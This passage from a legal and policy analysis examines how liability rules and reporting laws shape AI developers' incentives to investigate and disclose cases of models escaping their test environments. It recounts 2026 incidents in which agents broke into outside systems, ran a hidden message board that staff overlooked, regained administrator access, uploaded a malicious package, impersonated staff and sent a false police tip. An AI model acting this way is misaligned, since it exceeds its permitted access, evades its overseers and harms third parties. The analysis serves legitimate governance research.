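This disagreement affects how much the choice of liability rule matters for candor. If Weil is right, developers are not liable for many escapes under negligence, which is bad for victims but also means developers have less to lose by investigating. If Ramakrishnan is right, developers already have good reason to fear lawsuits, and switching to strict liability would make less difference.

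The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a narrower form of strict liability. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill for legislatures to adopt. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following, in one event or over any 12 months:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
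- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- property damage of at least $1 billion

The bill would apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause harm on this scale. Developers could not claim as a defense that the model acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost to smaller firms. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release.

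The bill would probably not apply to the running case unless the copies also disrupted critical infrastructure, because the harm reaches only $300 million even if the developer says nothing. The hospital would still have to rely on negligence. But the bill adds up harm over 12 months, so several smaller attacks by copies of one model could together cross the threshold. Victims in different states might not realize that their losses had a common source, but the developer could find out by comparing the attacks with its logs.

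The deadline for suing could also give developers a reason to stay silent. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury. If discovering the injury alone starts that period, a hospital's six years would begin when it found damaged records, even if it didn't know whose model was responsible.

### Evidence of cause and evidence of fault

Ramakrishnan argues that any rule requiring developers to pay compensation will discourage them from investigating and disclosing harm. Companies already have commercial reasons not to study the dangers of their products too closely, because bad findings can hurt their reputations, and lawsuits give them more. A company can use a record of careful testing to show that it took reasonable care, but a plaintiff may use the same record to prove that the product caused the injury. The record may also prove that the company knew of the danger,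 which can lead to punitive damages.

Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products also have an incentive to avoid investigation, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive is probably stronger for AI developers because they have no comparable regulator. It is also more worrying, because the public depends on developers to discover what frontier models can do.

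In his view, strict liability is worse than negligence in one respect and better in another.

Strict liability gives developers more reason than negligence does to avoid creating evidence that a particular model caused the damage. Causation is most of what a plaintiff has to prove under strict liability, so a document that proves it is more damaging to the developer. Negligence gives developers some reason to keep their models traceable. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing whether to publish a model's weights or offer access through a service that can log its use. Publication carries a higher risk of misuse, but it also makes it harder for the victims of a cyberattack to prove which model the attacker used. Both liability rules therefore reward the riskier choice, but only negligence makes the developer worry that a jury will find that choice careless. The same reasoning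 applies to a developer deciding how long to keep its test logs.

Strict liability gives a developer less reason than negligence does to avoid recording evidence of fault. If the engineer writes that colleagues had known about the gap in the sandbox for months, that sentence could decide a negligence case, but the hospital could win under strict liability without it. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem, because evidence of fault could still bring punitive damages and lead juries to award more for pain and suffering.

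An example with invented figures shows when each effect is likely to be stronger. Suppose the hospital has lost $50 million, and the developer is deciding whether to have its engineers write a full analysis of the logs. The hospital could obtain that analysis if it sued.

- If nobody outside knows whose model did the damage, the hospital has a 10 percent chance of proving it without the analysis and a 60 percent chance with it.
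- The hospital has a 30 percent chance of proving carelessness without the analysis. That rises to 60 percent if the analysis shows that the developer was careless, and falls to 10 percent if it shows that the developer was careful.

The table gives the change in the developer's expected damages, in millions of dollars, if its engineers write the analysis.

| What outsiders know | Strict liability | Negligence, if the developer was careless | Negligence, if the developer was careful |
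|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows whose model it was | +25 | +16.5 | +1.5 |
| Everybody knows whose model it was | 0 | +15 | −10 |

In the running example, nobody outside the company knows about the escape, so strict liability gives the developer more reason not to investigate than negligence does. Once a victim has traced an attack to the developer, a written analysis of the escape does not increase the damages owed under strict liability. Under negligence, the analysis could still cost a careless developer $15 million, but a careful developer has a reason to write one.

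The table leaves out punitive damages, which would make an analysis that shows carelessness more costly under either rule. It also leaves out the savings if studying one escape prevents another. Those savings are larger under strict liability because the developer would certainly owe damages for any harm that victims traced to it. A company that runs thousands of tests a week might therefore have good reason to read its logs under strict liability, even though each discovery could be expensive.

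Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule would have mixed effects. If the hospital could reach a jury by showing that the model had behaved like a criminal hacker, the developer would have a reason to keep logs and study them, because it would want records showing that it had been careful. But proof of whose model it was would become more valuable to the hospital, as it would under strict liability.

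He doubts that any change to liability rules could remove the incentive to avoid investigation. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to discover or disclose harm, but he concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and must give independent parties the power to check that they do.

### What the public learns from a lawsuit

In the 1990s, physicians' organizations in several countries lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability in medical malpractice, even though the change would make it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), attribute this to the information that comes out in court, which can hurt a doctor's reputation even though insurance usually pays the damages. In a negligence case, the parties argue over whether the doctor could have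 avoided the harm and how her work compares with that of other doctors. Under strict liability, they argue mainly over whether the treatment caused the injury.

Jacob and Shapira consider this an advantage of negligence. Patients, employers and regulators can use what they learn in court to avoid careless doctors, which gives doctors another reason to be careful. In the running case, a negligence suit could reveal who had approved the sandbox, whether the model had tried to leave it before, and why two weeks passed before anyone read the logs. Other developers could use that information to fix their own test environments. In a strict liability suit, the hospital might only need to show that copies of the model had damaged its records.

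These benefits depend on the hospital knowing whom to sue. The prospect of a public inquiry into its conduct gives the developer another reason to stay unidentified. If developers are like the doctors who preferred to risk paying more often, some might find it easier to admit an escape under strict liability, because they could pay for the damage without a public argument about whether they were careless.

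The difference between the rules may be smaller in practice. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs suing OpenAI over suicides and a homicide have made detailed allegations about the company's conduct. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025, alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Juries tend to award more when they think a defendant behaved badly, so lawyers have a reason to look for evidence of bad behavior even when they don't need it to win. They would have the same reason in a strict liability suit if the hospital asked for punitive damages.

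### Choosing not to know

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) offers a more general explanation for unread logs. It considers a company that is strictly liable for its employees' crimes. Monitoring employees reduces the number of crimes they commit, but it also makes the government more likely to find out about the remaining crimes, for which the company must pay. If the second effect outweighs the first, the company saves money by monitoring less.

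Suppose employees commit ten violations a year, the government discovers one in ten, and the penalty for each discovered violation is $10 million. The company expects to pay $10 million a year. If monitoring reduces violations to six but leaves records that let the government discover half of them, the company expects to pay $30 million. A larger penalty would not encourage monitoring, because it would multiply both amounts by the same factor.

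Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) distinguishes preventive measures, which make misconduct harder, from policing measures, which make wrongdoers more likely to face punishment. A stronger sandbox is a preventive measure. It reduces escapes without making the remaining ones easier to trace, so strict liability gives a developer a clear reason to build it. Detailed logs and a written analysis resemble policing measures, because they help outsiders identify the developer. A developer that responds only to strict liability might therefore spend heavily on its sandbox and very little on finding out what happened when the sandbox failed.

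Monitoring may not deter a model the way it can deter an employee, who may decide not to break the law if he expects the company to catch him. If it doesn't, the logs reduce escapes mainly by showing engineers what to fix, though that benefit could still be large. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about intentional wrongdoing, but they say the basic structure they recommend also suits unintentional harm under strict liability.

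They recommend high penalties, reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that did everything required of it would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection. For example, if an escape did $50 million of harm and the chance of detection was one half, the company would owe $100 million. Unlike pure negligence, this makes the company bear the full cost of the harm, and it still makes investigating worthwhile.

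Very heavy penalties can discourage companies from looking for problems if doing so doesn't reduce the penalties. Hamdani and Klement, writing after the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, argue that harsh firm-wide penalties might discourage monitoring in professional firms. An AI developer that feared a ruinous judgment might likewise be less willing to examine its logs.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) studied companies that audit their own compliance with environmental law. A regulator has to persuade these companies to look for violations and to correct them, but a fine that encourages correction can discourage looking. Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that fines could encourage both if the amount depended on how hard a company had looked.

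The figures from the running case show the problem. Suppose a full review of the test logs costs $1 million and has a 5 percent chance of finding an escape like the one in the running case. The developer has three choices:

- It can leave the logs unread. Silence about an escape has an expected cost of $30 million, so the developer expects to pay 5 percent of that, or $1.5 million.
- It can read the logs, quietly clean up any escape it finds and tell nobody. Cleaning up and staying silent costs $15 million for each escape, so with the review the expected cost is $1.75 million.
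- It can read the logs and report any escape, which costs $70 million if there is one. With the review, the expected cost is $4.5 million.

The developer's cheapest option is to leave the logs unread, even though reviewing them and reporting the findings would prevent an average of $12.5 million in harm to other people.

Now suppose lawmakers add a concealment surcharge large enough to make the developer report whatever it finds. A developer that reads its logs then expects to pay $4.5 million. Leaving the logs unread still costs $1.5 million, because the surcharge does not apply to a developer that never knew of the escape. The saving from ignorance therefore grows from $250,000 to $3 million, and the developer becomes less likely to learn anything it could report.

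Lawmakers could close this gap by applying the surcharge both to developers that knew and to those that failed to look. In this example, the surcharge would have to be at least $600 million, which many companies could not pay. A regulator would also have to judge whether a developer had looked hard enough. Records of who opened which logs, and when, would help, but a developer could pass a crude test by running an automatic search that it expected to find nothing.

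Negligence law can already penalize a developer for not investigating, because a reasonable developer might be expected to read its logs. But the hospital would have to show that reading them would have prevented its loss. If the copies damaged the hospital's records an hour after the test ended, a review the next morning would have come too late. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax this kind of requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

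### How lawyers keep breach investigations off paper

Evidence from data breaches suggests that companies often investigate but avoid writing down what they find. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, the technical specialists who work out how an intruder got in. After a breach, a lawyer often hires and directs the investigators, partly because attorney-client privilege can protect communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule can protect material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

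None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report. About half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because in a report "we would have to document all the screw ups".

Several lawyers said they changed their practice after court rulings in 2020, including one about a breach at the bank Capital One, made them doubt that privilege would protect a report. One lawyer obtained written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling and in fewer than a quarter afterwards. Their doubts were reasonable. According to Jenner & Block's *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider*, an article by one of the firm's partners discusses twelve cases since 2015, and courts ordered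 companies to disclose their breach consultants' material in nine of them. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes a law firm's advice that companies consider having no investigative reports at all.

The lack of written reports can make another breach more likely. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that they struggled to explain complicated recommendations aloud, and that lawyers often garbled them when passing them on. Technical staff had no document to show managers when asking for money to fix a problem. Companies were also more likely to allow a report when the investigation reflected well on them, which left less documentation of the worst failures.

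In the running case, the engineer might explain the escape to a lawyer by phone and be told not to write anything down. The logs would still exist, but they might run to millions of lines, and the engineer could need weeks to work out which gap the model had used. If the engineer then left the company, the next team might build a new sandbox with the same gap.

The study gives less support to the idea that liability stops companies from looking at all. Most interviewees thought the lack of legal protection for pre-breach security assessments was a theoretical problem, because the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would obtain the assessment. Some lawyers disagreed, and several said they toned down alarming assessments or kept them from becoming final. A developer with escaped copies of its model still running has an even more urgent reason to read its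 logs, but less reason to review thousands of old tests that appear to have ended normally.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are. They found many of the lawyers through insurers' lists of approved firms, and they did not interview companies' own general counsels or compare liability rules. Still, one lawyer feared that a plaintiff would cite a recommendation the company had not followed as evidence of negligence. Such evidence of fault would matter less under strict liability. The study therefore shows that the threat of negligence claims can suppress written analysis, but not that strict liability would suppress more.

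Cyber insurers had trouble learning which security measures worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied sometimes didn't want the details of an incident on record. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect something similar with AI. Heavier liability would lead more developers to buy insurance, and insurers might respond by bringing in lawyers early or requiring symbolic safeguards, which would reduce what developers owe without making their systems safer. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) argues that rules requiring better disclosure of AI incidents could help insurers price a wider range of risks.

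The largest developers may rely less on insurers than a typical company with a data breach does, but their lawyers would have the same reasons to avoid putting an analysis in writing. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest keeping the analysis of an incident confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, while requiring the company to disclose specific technical evidence about what happened. In the running case, the developer might have to disclose the addresses of the rented servers, the dates of the attacks and any features that identify the copies, but the engineer's account of the mistakes behind the escape would stay out of court. The hospital might lose a negligence case without that account, but it could usually manage without it under strict liability.

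## How developers disclosed escapes in 2026

Several AI developers published long accounts of escapes in 2026, whereas lawyers often avoid putting the results of data-breach investigations in writing. No strict liability rule applied to the developers, and few laws clearly required them to report escapes. Their accounts, along with victims' statements and news reports, give approximate dates for when an escape happened, when someone detected it, when the victim or a government learned of it, and when the public did.

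### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, a few days after AI agents broke into its production systems and took credentials and some internal data. The company had detected the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials,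 and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on July 21.

OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection and the public a day later. But by then it probably had little chance of keeping the incident secret, because Hugging Face already had a clue that pointed to OpenAI.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to discover what its agents were doing:

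- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

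The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of the message board, which other staff had already seen. A rule that penalizes a company for hiding what it knows would be hard to apply in such a case, because a court would have to decide whether the company knew about an escape when only a few employees had seen signs of it.

OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the software service, about a security flaw on July 6, the day after the investigation began. Software companies have long-standing customs for reporting flaws to each other, but agents secretly working together did not fit a familiar category. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which teams must respond and who decides whether to notify affected parties.

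OpenAI published two accounts on August 26. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report has almost the same sentence, but with "could" instead of "should". The difference may be accidental, but the first version would be much more useful to a plaintiff in a negligence case. The security firm CrowdStrike assisted outside counsel in OpenAI's investigation, the same structure that Schwarcz and colleagues found in data breach investigations. The lawyers' involvement did not prevent a detailed public report in this case.

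OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. He calls this an excellent precedent. But nearly all the data covered July 7 to July 13, and the agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

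Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, add that three researchers had six days to investigate and relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They object that the company responsible chose the investigators and what they could see. The evidence about the missed warnings matters most for judging how OpenAI handled the escape, and almost all of it comes from OpenAI.

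OpenAI's disclosure drew a mixed response. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's collaboration. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, called the incident a crime but welcomed OpenAI's decision to disclose it. The European Union's AI Office later opened an investigation.

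### Four developers and one testing vendor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the check on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered other organizations' systems. On July 27 it told the three victims and Irregular, the security testing firm whose environment Claude had been using. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

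The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. In one of the incidents, Claude had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's automated defenses detected this part of the attack and removed the package after about an hour, but did not trace it to Anthropic. The company learned about it only from its July review.

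Irregular then reviewed its logs and found that other clients' models had also attacked real systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July and later confirmed that all four cases were part of the same issue. The public learned of the breaches in stages. Constantin dates them to May, although Anthropic's earliest was in April.

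| Developer | How it learned | When it told the public | What happened first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, July 24 | July 30 | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, July 29 | August 4 | Anthropic published its report |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | August 5 | The Information broke the story |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | September 18 | The Wall Street Journal asked about it |

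OpenAI (2026) published its account six days after hearing from Irregular, and Anthropic also took six days to report after its discovery. Meta confirmed its case in a statement covered by Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), but Fortune (2026) credits The Information with reporting it first. Sources for that story, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta had known about the incident for only about a week, so it may have been preparing an announcement when the story appeared.

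Google kept quiet for much longer, although it knew in July that Gemini had broken into three companies and saw its competitors disclose similar incidents. According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted on Willison's weblog (2026), Google didn't think the hacks warranted public disclosure, because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) also reports that Gemini retrieved no information.

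Google's reason has some merit, because people might stop paying attention if every harmless intrusion led to a public announcement. But Google was judging the seriousness of its own incident, and outsiders could not check that judgment without knowing the incident had happened. Other developers might also have learned something from a case in which the model stopped.

Irregular knew about all four cases but did not publish first. It explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had waited until every client involved had spoken publicly, "out of respect for their respective processes". CyberScoop covered the post in mid-August, about a month before Google's confirmation, so anyone who relied on it would have had no reason to suspect that another developer was involved. Irregular said it had made sure the affected parties heard about the incidents, and victims need that notice more urgently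 than the public does. Still, a vendor that depends on developers for business is less reliable at exposing incidents than a victim or a journalist.

The British AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed its incident about as quickly as the faster companies. It began a test on July 25, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The institute told OpenAI on August 3 and the public a day later. It had found 19 cases of unsanctioned activity in 122 test attempts, two of them involving an OpenAI model. One outside programmer had already warned publicly that code from an agent contained malware, apparently without knowing that he was arguing with a model under test.

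Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute worked with GitHub, the code-sharing site where the incident happened, to notify the people the agents had contacted. The institute had no AI product to protect, which suggests that a week between detection and publication may be ordinary investigation time rather than reluctance to disclose.

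### Notice to governments

OpenAI was slower to report a breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents was responsible, then told the government by emailing a general public inbox. The international press had reported the case by late September. OpenAI later apologized for sharing nothing until it had finished its investigation.

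The company's handling of Hugging Face shows that it could move faster. On July 20 it contacted Hugging Face while it was still unsure whether the two incidents were connected, and the exchange helped both companies work out what had happened. If an Australian official had learned of the breach a month earlier, they could have started checking the portal's records then. Sending the warning to a public inbox risked further delay, because the staff who read such messages may not work on computer security.

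OpenAI's chief strategy officer said in October that new monitoring would let staff intervene immediately if a model in training misused the internet. That could shorten an escape, but it does not determine how soon the victim learns of it. In August, OpenAI had promised clearer notification procedures for tests run by outside firms. Fischer and Presta report that it later joined Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia in signing a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits.

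Anthropic disclosed a second set of incidents on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It didn't name the websites. Two people with knowledge of the incidents told The New York Times, as quoted by Willison, that agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department form. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

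In another of these incidents, a Claude model sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where it ended up in spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both 2026) covered the case. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They were concerned that a convincing false tip could have sent detectives after the wrong person, whereas a developer may think such an incident trivial because its model did no lasting damage.

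### Cases that outsiders found first

By mid-September, outside researchers had published two further cases involving OpenAI's agents. The first report, by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, described agents that had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. A week later, three of the four reported that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, and described the attack as undisclosed.

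The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own systems. In early October it confirmed that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. According to Willison, the edits appear to have begun on May 12, almost five months before the foundation announced them.

These cases became known because the agents left traces on public websites, including wiki messages that researchers could read without OpenAI's help. An intrusion into a private company's database would leave no such public traces, so the escapes that outsiders discover are likely to be skewed toward those involving public websites.

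It is also unclear whether OpenAI knew about the RubyGems attack before the researchers published, so it may have concealed the attack or may not have read the logs.

### Two reports about one test

A case from October involved much smaller organizations. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to break into its database, and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they twice got back to the real one.

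Both organizations published reports on the same day in November. Neely (2026) notes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that no regulator required either report, and that Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testing firms get informed consent before a test, actively monitor the test and report fully afterwards.

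Neely thinks both organizations were candid because each was certain the other would publish. That is consistent with the economic argument, but it limits how far the case applies to the running example, in which no victim knows about the escape. Neely also acknowledges that both organizations had reputational reasons to be open. A firm that sells testing may attract clients by showing that it investigates its mistakes.

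### Whether any model copied itself

None of these cases is known to have involved unauthorized replication. Anthropic stated that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the company's three July incidents. The Hugging Face attack looked most like replication, because about 700 agents took part and moved their control systems from one public service to another. But OpenAI had started those agents and could end them by stopping its tests.

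Some of the danger remained after the runs ended. On July 19, agents based on a different OpenAI model found a key and code that earlier agents had left in an internal storage system, and used them to regain administrator access. Working copies of a model on rented servers could do much more after the developer thought it had ended the escape. The 2026 cases therefore provide no direct evidence about situations like the running example, in which silence does the most harm.

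### Why the delays do not test strict liability

Much of the delay in disclosing escapes in 2026 came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incident, then published it six days later. A safe harbor for self-reporting could have shortened only those six days. To find the incident earlier, Anthropic would have needed a reason to read its transcripts sooner.

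Once developers knew about an escape, their behavior varied too much for one explanation. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack when exposure was likely, and Google waited until a newspaper contacted it, as the economic argument would predict. Anthropic's behavior is harder to explain this way. Two of its victims had noticed nothing, yet it told them within three days of finding the incidents. It may have expected Irregular or the victims to reveal the incidents, or seen some advantage in reporting before others did. Its announcement listed several ways its incidents compared favorably with OpenAI's, including that it had found them through a proactive review. It may also simply have thought the victims deserved to know.

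No developer in these cases faced strict liability for an escape, though all faced some legal risk because victims could try to sue for negligence. The record therefore cannot show how strict liability would have changed disclosure. Testing that would require comparing similar developers under different rules, or the same developers before and after a change in the law.

The cases show that disclosure can be slow even without strict liability. OpenAI attributed its delay in Australia to an unfinished investigation. Google applied its own standard for which incidents were serious enough to disclose, and no clear legal duty overrode it. Concern for reputation probably contributed too, though the evidence is indirect, since no company gave it as a reason. Keeping negligence as the liability rule would leave all these causes of delay in place. Strict liability might still make delays worse by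 increasing the amount developers would owe.

### How many escapes stayed hidden

The public cases are a small part of what developers and evaluators have seen. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. An OpenAI employee told Booth in July that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Some discoveries depended on luck. Booth reports that Anthropic learned of one case of unauthorized access when the model emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park.

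Developers may not know how many escapes have occurred. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that before the July incidents it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Its July search found six problematic runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random 1 percent sample of those transcripts would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10 percent sample would have had about a 47 percent chance.

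A reviewer who opened the right transcript could still have missed the real intrusion. Irregular explained that its tests ask models to carry out cyberattacks, so ordinary logs are full of suspicious activity, and that the real intrusions usually came after hundreds of steps.

The cases that outside researchers found on public websites and published were new, which suggests that developers' disclosures were incomplete. If developers had already disclosed nearly everything, the researchers would mostly have found known incidents. But researchers seldom publish reports of known incidents, so nobody can use the proportion of new cases in those reports to estimate how many remain undisclosed.

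The disclosures also depended on one another. Anthropic searched its transcripts because of OpenAI's announcement, and Irregular told OpenAI about its own case two days after hearing from Anthropic. Without the first disclosure, most of the incidents in Irregular's tests might still be unnoticed in the logs.

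## Legal duties to report and penalties for silence

A legal duty to report escapes raises the expected cost of silence, because a developer that says nothing risks a penalty on top of everything else it would owe. In the running case, silence has an expected cost of $30 million without such a duty, while reporting costs $70 million. A safe harbor would instead lower the cost of reporting. The duty also leaves victims' claims intact.

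A developer must report an escape only if the escape fits the legal definition of an incident and the developer knows about it. A duty to report therefore does little unless developers must also look for escapes. A penalty for silence deters only developers that think they might be caught.

### Reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California acted first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. It is the first state law to require independent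 safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's was in force during the escapes of 2026. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models.

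| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident, usually involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | Same | Same | Serious incident, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Without undue delay |
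| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Same | Same | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle these risks | None in the act | Yes, for staff who handle these risks | Under a separate EU directive |
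| Limits on using a report in enforcement or lawsuits | None | None | None | None in Article 55 |

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states use nearly identical definitions. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
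- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or damage property by over $1 billion.

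The attack on Hugging Face did not clearly meet this definition. It killed or injured nobody, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Deception is the closest match, because OpenAI's agents used a message board that staff overlooked for weeks and took control of an internal software service. The exception for tests might not help OpenAI, since the company was testing the agents' hacking skills rather than their willingness to deceive it. But California's attorney general would have to show that the agents used deception against OpenAI and their behavior demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition.

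The developer in the running case could probably stay silent too. Even if the copies keep running and do $300 million of damage, that is below the $1 billion threshold. If a copy corrupted the hospital's records and a patient received the wrong drug as a result, the developer would have to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. But that report would come too late to serve as the early warning that could have held the harm to $50 million.

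All three laws also require developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it may not fix the problem of the late trigger. An event in which copies were threatening a hospital's equipment but had not yet hurt anyone might not qualify.

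### When the clock starts

California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's deadline can begin at that same point, or when the developer formally determines that an incident has occurred.

The difference matters when knowledge is spread across a company. Several OpenAI teams had seen signs of trouble before the Hugging Face attack, but nobody had connected them. A developer in that position could argue in California that it had not yet discovered anything. The argument would be weaker in New York and Illinois, where a company can't postpone the deadline by avoiding a conclusion. A court would still have to decide whether what a few engineers knew counts as the developer's knowledge.

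A developer can meet a short deadline before it finishes investigating, because the first report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, and the developer can amend it later. But none of the three laws requires the developer to tell the victims. Even if the developer reported the escape to a state office, the hospital might not know to check its systems.

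The reporting deadline never starts for a developer that never opens its logs. The states address this only indirectly, by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and penalizing those that don't follow it. The framework must describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents. If it promised that engineers would review every test within a week, leaving a log unread for two weeks would be a violation, whatever the log contained. But developers write their own frameworks, so they can reduce the risk of a violation by promising less.

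Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will have access to the materials it needs to judge whether the developer followed its framework, and might notice if nobody was reading the logs. The law does not require the auditor to search the logs for unreported escapes.

### Who can use a report

Neither a journalist nor the hospital can obtain an incident report from these state agencies through a public-records request. That protects a developer from some bad publicity, but not from the officials who enforce the law. Illinois developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who alone can seek penalties. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's emergency services office may pass them to the governor, the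 legislature, state agencies or the federal government.

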